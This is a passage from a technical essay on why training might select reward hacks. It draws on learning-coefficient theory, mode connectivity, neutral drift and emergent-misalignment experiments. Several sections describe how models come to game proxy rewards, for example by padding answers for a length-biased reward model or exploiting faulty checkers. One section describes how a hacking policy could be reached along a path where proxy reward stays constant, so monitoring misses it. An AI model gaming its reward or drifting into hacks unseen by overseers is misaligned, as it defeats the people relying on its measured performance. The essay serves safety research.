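The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight that this rule gives to the region. For a small region around a solution and a large n,

F ≈ nG + λ log n

A region with lower free energy has more probability. The two terms of the free energy come from a rough calculation. The factor at the solution is e^(−nG). Nearby settings contribute much only if their regret is within about 1/n of the solution's, and the volume of the settings that do is proportional to (1/n)^λ, by the definition of λ. The region's total is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ), and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that, approximately nG + λ log n.

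Now compare a simple policy A with a complex policy B that has lower regret. Their free energies are equal when n(G_A − G_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n, which gives the critical sample size n*:

n*/log n* = (λ_B − λ_A)/(G_A − G_B)

The region around A has more probability until the number of episodes, n, reaches n*. After that, the region around B has more, because n grows faster than log n and the difference in regret outweighs the difference in complexity.

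For example, suppose A has a regret of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20, and B has a regret of 0.02 and a coefficient of 60. The right-hand side is 40/0.08 = 500, so n* is about 4,170 episodes. The switch is abrupt. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are about 130,000 to 1 in favour of A at 4,000 episodes, and more than 13 million to 1 in favour of B at 4,400. If B's advantage in regret were half as large, n* would rise to about 9,120.

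The theorem requires that no episode earn more reward than the best policy earns on average from the same starting situation. This holds if the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can compute an optimal policy. A solution that is only a local minimum of regret must also meet another condition, which researchers need to check case by case.

### Three policies in a cheese gridworld

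Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-by-13 grid whose outer squares are walls. A mouse has to find a cheese in the remaining 11-by-11 area, and the two can be placed in 14,520 ways. Reaching the cheese in T steps earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.98, a 20-step route earns about 0.68. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a uniformly random square in the rest. They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with a basic policy-gradient method.

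The mouse's behaviour changed in stages:

- In phase 1, it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner by a shortest route, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
- In phase 3, it takes a shortest route to the cheese.

The network stayed in each of the first two phases for a long time and then changed quickly. At each change, regret dropped sharply while the estimated coefficient jumped, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Across 25 random seeds, the coefficient averaged 28.4 (standard deviation 5.7) in phase 1, 126.2 (47.0) in phase 2 and 328.7 (85.2) in phase 3, so the estimates varied a lot between runs in the later phases. The researchers chose this setting because it gave the largest share of runs with both transitions.

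With γ = 0.99, which penalises delay less, the network skipped the corner-seeking phase in two of the settings and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping the main run after 2,000 steps would have produced a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. Corner-seeking is an example of an unwanted policy that appears first and disappears with more training, but it isn't a reward hack, because it earns less reward than cheese-seeking.

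In the second half of phase 3, the coefficient gradually fell even though the policy hardly changed. The coefficient is therefore a property of the particular weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same policy with different coefficients.

### Whether training favours the lower coefficient

Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between their Bayesian formula and gradient descent is "yet to be formally characterized". The formula compares all regions of parameter space at once and has no starting point, whereas gradient descent moves one network from its current parameters. So a region's low free energy does not show that a path of rising reward leads to it. The number of training episodes may also not correspond to n in any simple way.

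The gridworld results support the predicted order more strongly than they support the explanation for it. Complexity would also rise during training if better policies needed more detail, whether or not training weighs reward against the coefficient. A stricter test would be to measure the coefficients and regrets, calculate n*, and check whether the transition happens at n*. Elliott and colleagues instead predicted the timing of the first transition by fitting a formula to the discount factor and the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese.

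In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change the coefficients and see whether this affected training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings like `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them.

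On the original data, most networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the left-out strings was 31%. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the coefficient of each rule. They then added strings of correctly nested brackets followed by two extra closing brackets. Both rules classify these strings correctly, but adding them raised the nesting rule's coefficient and barely affected the counting rule's. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count.

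A different set of added strings raised average accuracy to about 50%. Wang and Murfet had designed the set to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but it lowered that coefficient and lowered the nesting rule's by more.

In both cases, training moved towards the rule whose relative coefficient had fallen. This is better evidence than a correlation, but new training strings also change the gradients at every step, so they could have influenced the outcome in some other way. Wang and Murfet call the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior a hypothesis.

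### A simple hack against a complex honest policy

Neither experiment involved a reward hack, so applying the formula to reward hacking is an inference. The relevant regret is measured under the proxy reward, because training uses that reward. If a hack earns the most proxy reward, an honest policy has positive regret no matter how well it does the intended task.

| Higher proxy reward | Lower coefficient | What the formula would predict |
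|---|---|---|
| Hack | Hack | The hack at every stage |
| Hack | Honest policy | The honest policy first, then the hack |
| Honest policy | Hack | The hack first, then the honest policy |
| Honest policy | Honest policy | The honest policy at every stage |
| Equal | Either | The simpler policy, more strongly as training continues |

A simple hack that earns slightly less than a complex honest policy would therefore be temporary, like the corner-seeking mouse, and would disappear once training passed the critical sample size. A simple hack that earns more than the honest policy would persist, because both terms of the formula favour it.

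A complex hack that earns more than the honest policy is harder to notice in advance. Suppose A is the honest policy and B is the hack in the numerical example above. A trial run of 2,000 episodes would look honest, while a full run of 10,000 would end in the hack. Designers couldn't calculate the switching point beforehand, because they would need the coefficient of a hack they hadn't yet found. The formula also doesn't account for whether the network ever tries the hack during training.

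In the boat race, dithering and sailing laps earn the same reward, so which policy is more likely would depend on their coefficients. The odds in favour of the policy with the lower coefficient would grow as n raised to the difference between the two coefficients. Ignoring constants, a difference of 1 would give odds of roughly 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 episodes. An agent that dithers at the first arrow can do anything on six of the eight tiles, which suggests a lower coefficient than for sailing laps, where every tile matters. Confirming this would require measuring both coefficients in the trained networks.

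Elliott and colleagues suggest another way simplicity could lead to hacking. Designers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and use its score as the proxy. A rule such as "longer answers are better" may fit the preference data almost as well as a real judgement of quality while being much simpler. If the reward model learns the simple rule, a language model trained on its scores can earn reward by padding its answers.

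### Better weights nearby

The local learning coefficient describes the surroundings of a solution that training has already found. Solution density describes what lies within reach of a starting point. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define it as the probability that random noise in the weights raises a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for its score on a task, and ε for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each weight. If one random change in a hundred reaches the margin, 69 random changes give an even chance of finding at least one that does. The fraction of changes that reach the margin is closer to Schaper and Louis's φ, the chance that a mutation of the current shape produces a particular new one, than to frequency across the whole space.

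Gan and Isola measured the density of better-performing models around Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using tasks such as arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. This density rose with model size for several margins of improvement. Most of the models near the small ones performed worse, while the large ones had many better models nearby.

However, the neighbourhoods being compared also have a larger radius in larger models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of d weights moves the model a total distance of about 0.001√d, which is about 22 for the smallest model and 179 for the largest.

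The improved models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that a change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. This specialisation increased with model size.

A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining creates these neighbourhoods. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise to its weights and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise barely changed the predictions. After pretraining on waves, lines and other curves, the noisy copies continued the line in different ways, and some fitted it well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve it.

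Random changes to the weights of large models improved them often enough for guessing to work as a training method. Gan and Isola generated thousands of these changes, kept the best 50 and had the resulting models vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this matched or beat standard methods in most of their tests. The standard methods included GRPO and evolution strategies, the latter of which also change weights at random, but over many rounds. Much of the gain came from voting, since the single best model did considerably worse. Voting also improved models trained with the standard methods.

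Part of the improvement had little to do with reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the voting models gained 19.0 percentage points from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of these gains, and it also accounted for a large part of GRPO's improvement.

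Gan and Isola measured task skills, not reward hacks. To find the density of hacks, researchers would need to score each altered model on both proxy and true reward, then count the models that gain proxy reward while losing true reward. A high count would mean that random search could soon find a hack, but a low count would be weaker evidence of safety, because gradient descent does not search at random.

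One existing measurement deals more directly with unwanted behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) shifts the weights of a safety-trained model in 100 random directions and records how often attacks on the model succeed. Such models stay safe close to their original weights, then abruptly lose their safety beyond a certain distance. If hacks follow a similar pattern, their density could be almost zero at one distance and much higher slightly further out, so researchers would have to measure it at several distances.

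Even an accurate measurement of the starting model isn't enough to predict what training will do. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and noted when hacks made up at least half of a model's attempts. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point than models that had hacked less. The timing also varied when the same starting model was trained with a different learning rate or problem order.

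### General and narrow misalignment

Local geometry might also affect how far bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others. Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained on examples of insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and through reinforcement learning that reinforces reward hacking.

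The spread is surprising because the training data do not require it. A model could fit the examples by learning only to write insecure code (narrow misalignment) or by becoming harmful in many situations (general misalignment). In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues argued from measures of efficiency and stability that training reaches the general solution much more easily, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). If the same holds for reward hacking, a model rewarded for exploiting one faulty checker could more easily learn to cheat in general than to exploit only that checker.

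Other experiments cast doubt on how general the effect is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on insecure code or bad advice, then asked them 822 questions taken from real conversations. They also measured how close each question was to the training data in the original model's internal activations. After training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

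Format also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

They also re-examined a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different harmful datasets change in nearly the same internal direction. Models trained on medical and financial advice changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between the models trained on medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

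These results suggest that narrow and general misalignment are two ends of a range, so anyone who claims that one is easier to reach has to specify how far the misalignment spreads and from which data. It may still be easier for misalignment to spread than to stay narrow.

The measurements are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also found no consistent sign of the sudden transition in the weights that earlier work had reported.

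According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and may not distinguish a loss of ability from a change in behaviour. A comparison between narrow and general solutions could therefore change with the scoring method even if the weights stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution directly by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, some runs should have fitted the training data equally well while behaving better on other questions. Small differences of this kind appeared at first, but they shrank as the researchers evaluated more of the models' answers.

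This result is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to reach, but the search was limited. Every run started from the same model, used the same data and updated only a small set of added weights. Training might reach a narrow solution from another starting point or with an added penalty for changes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues say that their runs may have ended in the same minimum or in different minima that all cause misalignment to spread. Researchers can't tell which from the training losses and alignment scores, and would need to examine the loss at weight settings between the trained models.

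## Low-loss paths between trained networks

In 2018, two groups found that curves of low loss join separately trained networks. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a trained solution with low loss. Researchers had previously pictured good solutions as the bottoms of separate valleys. The simplest path to examine between two networks is a straight line, made up of weighted averages of their weights, and the high loss researchers usually found there seemed to confirm that picture.

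If low-loss paths also connect honest policies to reward-hacking ones, then a network can change from one to the other without a drop in proxy reward. This does not show that training would follow such a path.

### Measuring a barrier

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of two networks and L for the loss. The loss barrier on the line between them is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds the level expected from the ends:

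barrier = max over α of [ L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the ends have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, the expected level halfway is 0.15. A loss of 0.90 there means a barrier of at least 0.75. Some studies measure the error rate instead of the loss, and subtract the plain average of the two ends.

The barrier on a straight line between two trained networks can be high enough to reduce accuracy to chance. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The VGG-16 networks misclassified about 7% of new images. Partway along the line between two of them, the error reached 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

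### Curves that avoid the barrier

Garipov and colleagues then let the path bend. They kept the two trained networks fixed and added a third weight setting, w, to steer a curve between them:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)w + t²θ₂

The curve φ(t) starts at one network at t = 0 and ends at the other at t = 1. Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss at φ(t), and adjusts w to reduce it. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve.

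The table gives the highest test error at the ends, on the line, and on the curve. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of the dataset, with 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | Ends | Straight line | Curve | Length of curve relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 1.55 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 2.13 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.83 |
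| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% | 1.52 |

A small recurrent language model gave a similar result. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was about 79 at the two trained networks, 616 at the worst point on the straight line between them, and 84 at the worst point on the curve.

A path of constant accuracy between two networks can be trivial. In some networks, shrinking the weights towards zero in the right proportions leaves every classification unchanged until the weights reach zero, so a path through zero joins any two such networks. But the loss rises a lot along this path, and the networks along each half all make the same predictions. The curves in the table pass through networks that make different predictions. Combining the predictions of one end with those of a network two-fifths of the way along the curve reduced errors as much as combining the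 two ends did.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method that chemists use to study how molecules rearrange. They placed a chain of weight settings on the straight line between two trained networks, then moved each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slid back towards the ends. Where the loss between neighbours remained high, they inserted more settings. For a DenseNet, a deep network, the training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.0005 for the trained networks and at most 0.0026 on the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Barriers were lower in deeper and wider networks.

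Draxler and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. Their example is a network that has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden units are enough, and swapping them gives an equally good network, but every path between the two arrangements misclassifies at least one input. A third unit removes this obstacle because it can do one unit's job while that unit changes roles. Spare units are similar in this way to neutral mutations in RNA, which let a population drift.

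### Straight lines and a shared start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied when loss stays low along a straight line between two trained networks. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the data in different random orders. They then measured the barrier in error rate along the line between the copies and counted anything below two percentage points as no barrier.

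Even when the copies started from identical random weights (k = 0), the error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared once the copies had shared the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both on CIFAR-10, and the first 16% to 20% for two larger networks on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs.

Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which could explain the smaller barriers. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for a full-length run no matter when the copies were made, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. For these classifiers, early training therefore determines which linearly connected region a run ends in.

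### Reordering the hidden units

Some barriers have nothing to do with behaviour. Suppose a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. Then

VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = Vσ(Wx + b)

so reordering the units, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves the output unchanged. The networks trained on the boat race had two hidden layers of 100 units, which allows (100!)² orderings, or about 10³¹⁶. Averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself mixes units that do different jobs, and can produce a high barrier between two networks that compute the same function.

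In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers appear between separately trained networks because their units are ordered differently. If one network's units are suitably reordered, the straight line to the other should have low loss. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with three algorithms that match the units of two networks. Matching removed the barrier between large ResNets but not between thin networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), the method worked only with one kind of normalisation and with layers 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation.

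*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that each pair of networks may need its own reordering to be connected. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the stronger claim that one reordering of a network connects it to all the others at once.

Reordering hidden units can also join solutions that no zero-loss path connects. A network with a single hidden unit and no non-linearity computes w₂w₁x. If the correct answer is x, its zero-loss solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = 1 and form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the branches must pass through w₁ = 0, where the output is zero. Wider linear networks have a similar split, which depends on the sign of a determinant. Swapping two units flips that sign, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that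 suitable reorderings connect all the zero-loss solutions when the weight matrices are invertible.

### Transformers and other recent models

Most of this early evidence came from image classifiers. Transformers have symmetries besides reordering, since some of their internal representations can be rotated without changing the output. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for these rotations and similar invertible changes. They were the first to find straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

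*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that vision models seem easier to align than language models, and cites evidence that very wide models tend to connect without alignment. But in general, straight lines between unaligned networks tend to cross a loss barrier, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026).

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found low-loss curves between pairs of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, and between pairs of small models that match pictures to captions. Their procedure starts at one network and moves a few layers at a time towards the other, retraining briefly after each move to bring the loss back down. It failed when they moved all the layers at once, and also when they retrained with plain SGD instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

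Low-loss paths therefore seem common in large networks, although the language models in these tests are small by current standards. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that no theorem covers every kind of deep network. Finding paths in new kinds of model has also required new search methods, so failing to find a path is weak evidence that none exists.

### Whether connected networks behave alike

Networks along a low-loss path all do well on the data used to measure the loss, but they may behave differently on other data.

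Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of a small output layer. A model can do well on the standard test by answering yes whenever the two sentences share the same words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly accept "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Other researchers had built a test from sentence pairs on which the shortcut fails.

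Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the special test with the five that did worst. On the standard test, lines between models in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between the groups tended to have a large one. Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed separate clusters. Differences in the order of units did not seem to explain the barriers, because the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* left the units in their original order.

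Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are therefore not always connected by a straight path of low loss. With longer training on the duplicate-question task, shortcut models near the boundary between clusters moved towards the better cluster, but those further inside their own cluster moved closer to its centre.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately created the difference in behaviour. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images and set its position by class, so a network could classify an image by the object or by the box. Networks trained with boxes used the box, and networks trained without them used the object. The researchers confirmed this by moving the box at random, or replacing the picture and leaving the box in place.

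Both kinds of network did well on images with correctly placed boxes. On those images, the loss stayed low along curves between the two kinds, like the curves Garipov and colleagues used, but not along straight lines, even after the units were reordered.

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected if the loss along the path between them also stays low on every altered version of the data. No such path can connect a network that uses the box to one that uses the object, because the first network already fails when the box moves.

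One conjecture is that if a barrier remains on the straight line between two networks after allowing for symmetries, the networks must use different features. The converse is false, because in a linear model with many perfect solutions, every point on the line between two of them is also a perfect solution, even if they use different features. The conjecture is also hard to apply, because a barrier might remain only because nobody has found the right symmetry. The thin networks in *Git Re-Basin* might use different features, or the algorithms might have missed a transformation that would remove the barrier.

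These barriers matter for removing unwanted behaviour. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 60% of the images had a box indicating their class, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. With a medium learning rate, the networks still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time when the rest of the picture was replaced. The researchers then added two terms to the loss, one to push the network to the far side of a barrier and one to reduce its response to the box. The rate fell to 8.75%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on images without boxes changed little, from 75.7% to 74.1%.

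If policies behave like these classifiers, retraining a hacking policy on episodes where the hack is impossible could improve its score on those episodes and leave the hack intact.

### Connected policies in reinforcement learning

Mode connectivity in supervised learning is mainly an experimental finding, but a theorem covers some cases of reinforcement learning. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove that the set of policies whose average reward per step is at least λ is connected for every λ. This means that a continuous path joins any two policies in the set without leaving it.

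The analysis starts with policies stored as tables, which list the probability of each action in each of a finite number of states. The theorem assumes that every policy is ergodic, meaning that it keeps returning to every state and its visits do not fall into a fixed cycle. Each policy π then spends a definite long-run share of its time, μ(s), in each state s. The share of steps on which it takes action a in state s is μ(s)π(a|s). The average reward J(π) is linear in these state-action shares, just as expected reward is linear in visit counts.

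To get from policy π₁ to policy π₂, Zeng and colleagues average the shares rather than the action probabilities. For α between 0 and 1, the policy on the path is

π_α(a|s) = [(1 − α)μ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + αμ₂(s)π₂(a|s)] / [(1 − α)μ₁(s) + αμ₂(s)]

In each state, the new policy is more like whichever original policy spends more time there. Under each original policy, the agent enters every state as often as it leaves. The averaged shares balance in the same way, and ergodicity allows only one set of balanced shares, so these must be the shares of the new policy. Therefore

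J(π_α) = (1 − α)J(π₁) + αJ(π₂)

and the average reward never falls below the lower of the two ends.

For neural networks, the theorem also requires that:

- each state has a different input;
- the activation function is strictly increasing and unbounded in both directions, like leaky ReLU;
- the first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are states, and each later layer is narrower than the one before.

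The proof first changes the weights of each network without changing its policy, until the first layer's outputs for the different states are linearly independent. It then makes the two networks' layers match one by one, adjusting the second layer to keep the policy fixed. Once the networks differ only in their second layer, changing that layer from one network's weights to the other's produces the policies π_α.

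### From honest policy to hack

The path does not depend on the reward function, and the formula for J holds for any reward. Suppose an honest policy and a reward-hacking policy earn the same proxy reward. Along the path between them, the true reward falls steadily from the honest policy's level to the hacking policy's, but the proxy reward stays constant, so monitoring only the proxy would not reveal the decline.

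The boat race has a simple path of this kind. The agent always moves clockwise, except on one arrow tile, where it moves on with probability p and steps back with probability 1 − p. With p = 1 it sails laps, and with p = 0 it reaches that tile and then moves back and forth between it and the previous corner. Starting from a corner, the agent alternates between corners and arrow tiles. It gains 3 − 1 = 2 points on each step onto an arrow tile and loses 1 on each step off, so it earns exactly 50 points in 100 steps for any p. Averaging equally how often the two policies make each move on each tile gives p = 0.2. In the long run, that agent completes half as many laps as one with p = 1.

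The theorem doesn't cover this board, because a dithering agent stops visiting most of the tiles. It would apply if the board occasionally replaced the agent's move with a random one. A first layer of 16 units would then be wide enough for the eight tiles. The networks that Leike and colleagues trained are easily wide enough, but the theorem also requires the layers to get narrower, and their two hidden layers are equally wide.

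### Comparison with accessible paths in evolution

Connectedness guarantees a path along which the proxy reward never falls below that of the lower-earning endpoint, but the reward can still rise and fall many times above that level. Along the path in the proof, the reward changes in proportion to α, so it never falls if the path starts at an untrained policy and ends at one that earns more. Such a path corresponds to an accessible path in evolution, which also allows neutral steps.

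Under the theorem's assumptions, an accessible path leads from the starting network to every policy the network can compute, whether hack or honest, that earns at least as much proxy reward as the start. The existence of a path therefore can't predict which of these policies training will reach, just as it was a poor predictor of whether the simulated RNA populations reached their target.

Training may miss the path partly because constructing it requires knowing the hack in advance. Suppose the hack depends on a state where the starting policy spends a millionth of its time and the hacking policy spends a tenth. At α = 0.001, the proxy reward has made only a thousandth of its total gain, but the formula gives the hack's behaviour a weight of 99% in that state. The policy therefore has to change almost completely in a state it rarely visits. Policy-gradient training learns from sampled episodes,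 so at the start it would have very little data from that state.

If the honest policy and the hack earn equal proxy reward, the path between them is flat, so the gradient does not push training along it. Even a path to a better solution can be mostly flat. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traces a path from a poor solution to the best one, using the same chain method as Draxler and colleagues. The loss along this path is nearly level and slightly bumpy until it drops sharply near the end, which makes the path extremely hard for gradient descent to follow.

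The theorem also sets no limit on the path's length. The longest path that Garipov and colleagues report was about 3.5 times as long as the straight line, but it joined two already trained networks. Most studies of mode connectivity begin with two such networks, whereas the biologists began with a random sequence and searched for a target. To study a hack as these studies do, researchers would first have to produce it, for example by training on demonstrations of it, and then measure the proxy reward on paths from the usual starting model. Huang and colleagues needed only one trained agent for the search that exposed a hack in a gridworld.

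Low-loss paths in supervised learning also resemble neutral components more than accessible paths. They can be followed in either direction, whereas an accessible path that gains fitness can be followed in only one. The loss can also rise slightly along them, which is not allowed on an accessible path. On the DenseNet path, the training loss rose to about five times its value at the ends, though the rise was still small enough that noisy training could probably cross it.

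Language models cannot practically meet the theorem's width condition. The state is the text so far, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible texts of just four tokens, so the first layer would need over 10¹⁹ units.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Zeng and colleagues mention a related control problem in which the corresponding set is connected when the controller observes the full state but can be disconnected when it observes only part of it. They leave open whether the same happens in reinforcement learning.

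## Drift along directions that do not change performance

Neutral drift brought new shapes within reach of Fontana and Schuster's RNA population without lowering its fitness. Trained networks also have many directions in parameter space along which their measured performance barely changes. Drift along these directions during training could bring a network close to a reward hack while its reward stays level. The amount of drift depends on the training method. Gradient descent without noise doesn't move along flat directions. Evolution strategies (ES) score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move the weights towards the better ones, which produces drift along every flat direction at once.

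### Populations drift towards robust sequences

In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen showed that a population drifting over a neutral component concentrates on sequences with many neutral neighbours rather than spreading evenly. These sequences lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so they leave more descendants.

To calculate the effect, write the component as a matrix A, with a 1 for every pair of sequences that a single mutation links and a 0 for every other pair. In the long run, the share of the population at each sequence is proportional to the matching entry of the vector v that satisfies

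Av = λv

for the largest possible λ. The average individual then has λ neutral neighbours. Simulated RNA populations closely matched this prediction.

Suppose a component has ten sequences, with one central sequence that has the other nine as neutral neighbours, while each of those nine has only the central one. Then λ = 3. A quarter of the population ends up at the centre, so the average individual has 3 neutral neighbours, compared with an average of 1.8 over the ten sequences.

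This concentration requires a varied population. *Population size effects in evolutionary dynamics on neutral networks and toy landscapes* (Sumedha, Martin and Peliti) compares populations with a single walker that tries random mutations and stays put whenever a mutation would be harmful. The walker spends equal time at every sequence, so it averages only 1.8 neutral neighbours in the example. A population behaves like the walker when its size multiplied by its mutation rate is small, because its members are then nearly identical.

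*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the theory to an enzyme evolving in the laboratory, counting a gene as neutral if it kept at least 75% of the original gene's activity. The estimate of λ was 51% of the number of possible single-letter mutants. This was higher than the average number of neutral neighbours in the component, so some genes had more than others.

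Ordinary gradient training moves one network, so it is more like the walker than the population. Evolution strategies (ES) is closer to a population, because each update depends partly on whether most perturbed copies of the network score well.

### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, robustness can outweigh speed of reproduction. Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they took pairs of programs with a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The programs adapted to the low rate had higher fitness and outcompeted the others at low mutation rates, but they lost once the mutation rate was high enough. According to *Fluctuating environments select for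 short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, researchers later extended the experiments to phage, viruses that infect bacteria.

A simple formula gives the reason. Suppose a type makes A copies of itself per generation, each copy carries U mutations on average, and a share ρ of mutations is neutral. If copies with any harmful mutation leave no descendants, the type grows each generation by a factor of

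A e^(−U(1 − ρ))

Let the fast type have A = 1.5 and ρ = 0.2, and the robust type A = 1 and ρ = 0.8. At U = 0.1 the factors are 1.38 and 0.98, so the fast type wins. At U = 1.5 they are 0.45 and 0.74, so the robust type wins. The winner changes at U ≈ 0.68, a critical mutation rate in the terminology of *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*.

The effect also occurs in artificial neural networks that copy themselves with errors. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer during the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. However, those networks evolved by mutation and selection, so the result may not apply to gradient descent.

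In reward hacking, survival of the flattest would favour the policy whose proxy reward falls least when noise disturbs the weights. This could be the honest policy or the hack.

### Walking along flat directions on purpose

Huang and colleagues built a method for exploring the flat directions around a trained network, called Hessian Null Space Continuation. It starts from a trained network with weights θ₀, called the anchor, and measures how far another network's outputs differ from the anchor's on a fixed set of inputs:

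L(θ) = ½ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

Here f_θ(x) is the output of the network with weights θ on input x. At the anchor, L and its gradient are zero, so the effect of a small step depends on curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and each of its eigenvectors is a direction with curvature λ. A step of length r in that direction raises L by about ½λr². With r = 0.01, the rise is 0.05 if λ = 1,000 but only 0.00000005 if λ = 0.001. The directions with λ close to zero make up the approximate null space.

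The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a small step within the null space.
2. Take a few steps of gradient descent on L, to correct any change in the outputs.
3. If L is still above a chosen limit, recompute the Hessian and its null space at the current weights.

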